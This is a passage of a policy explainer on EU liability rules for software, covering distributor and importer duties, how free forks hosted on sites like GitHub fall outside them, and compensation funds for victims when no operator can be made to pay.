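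EU law already imposes duties on distributors. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a shop that sells software must check that the software carries the required safety marking. Under the liability directive, a distributor can be liable if a victim asks who in the EU is responsible for a product and the distributor can't answer within a month. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. If the product comes from outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer. These rules give sellers a good reason to know who supplies their products.

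Free forks mostly fall outside these duties. The European Union states that merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't make it available on the market. A person who downloads Ben's fork from another continent also has no importer to sue. Lawmakers could extend the duties to sites such as GitHub, but those sites couldn't examine every fork closely and would probably remove harmless ones too. A narrower duty would require sites to act on specific complaints, such as one showing that a fork is advertised for fraud.

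If nobody can be made to pay, the directive allows countries to compensate victims from a special fund, preferably without using taxpayers' money. Such a fund could pay for the visitor's arm if the storage company had gone bankrupt. But it would give operators no reason to keep the limits on their agents unless they paid into it according to the risks they took.
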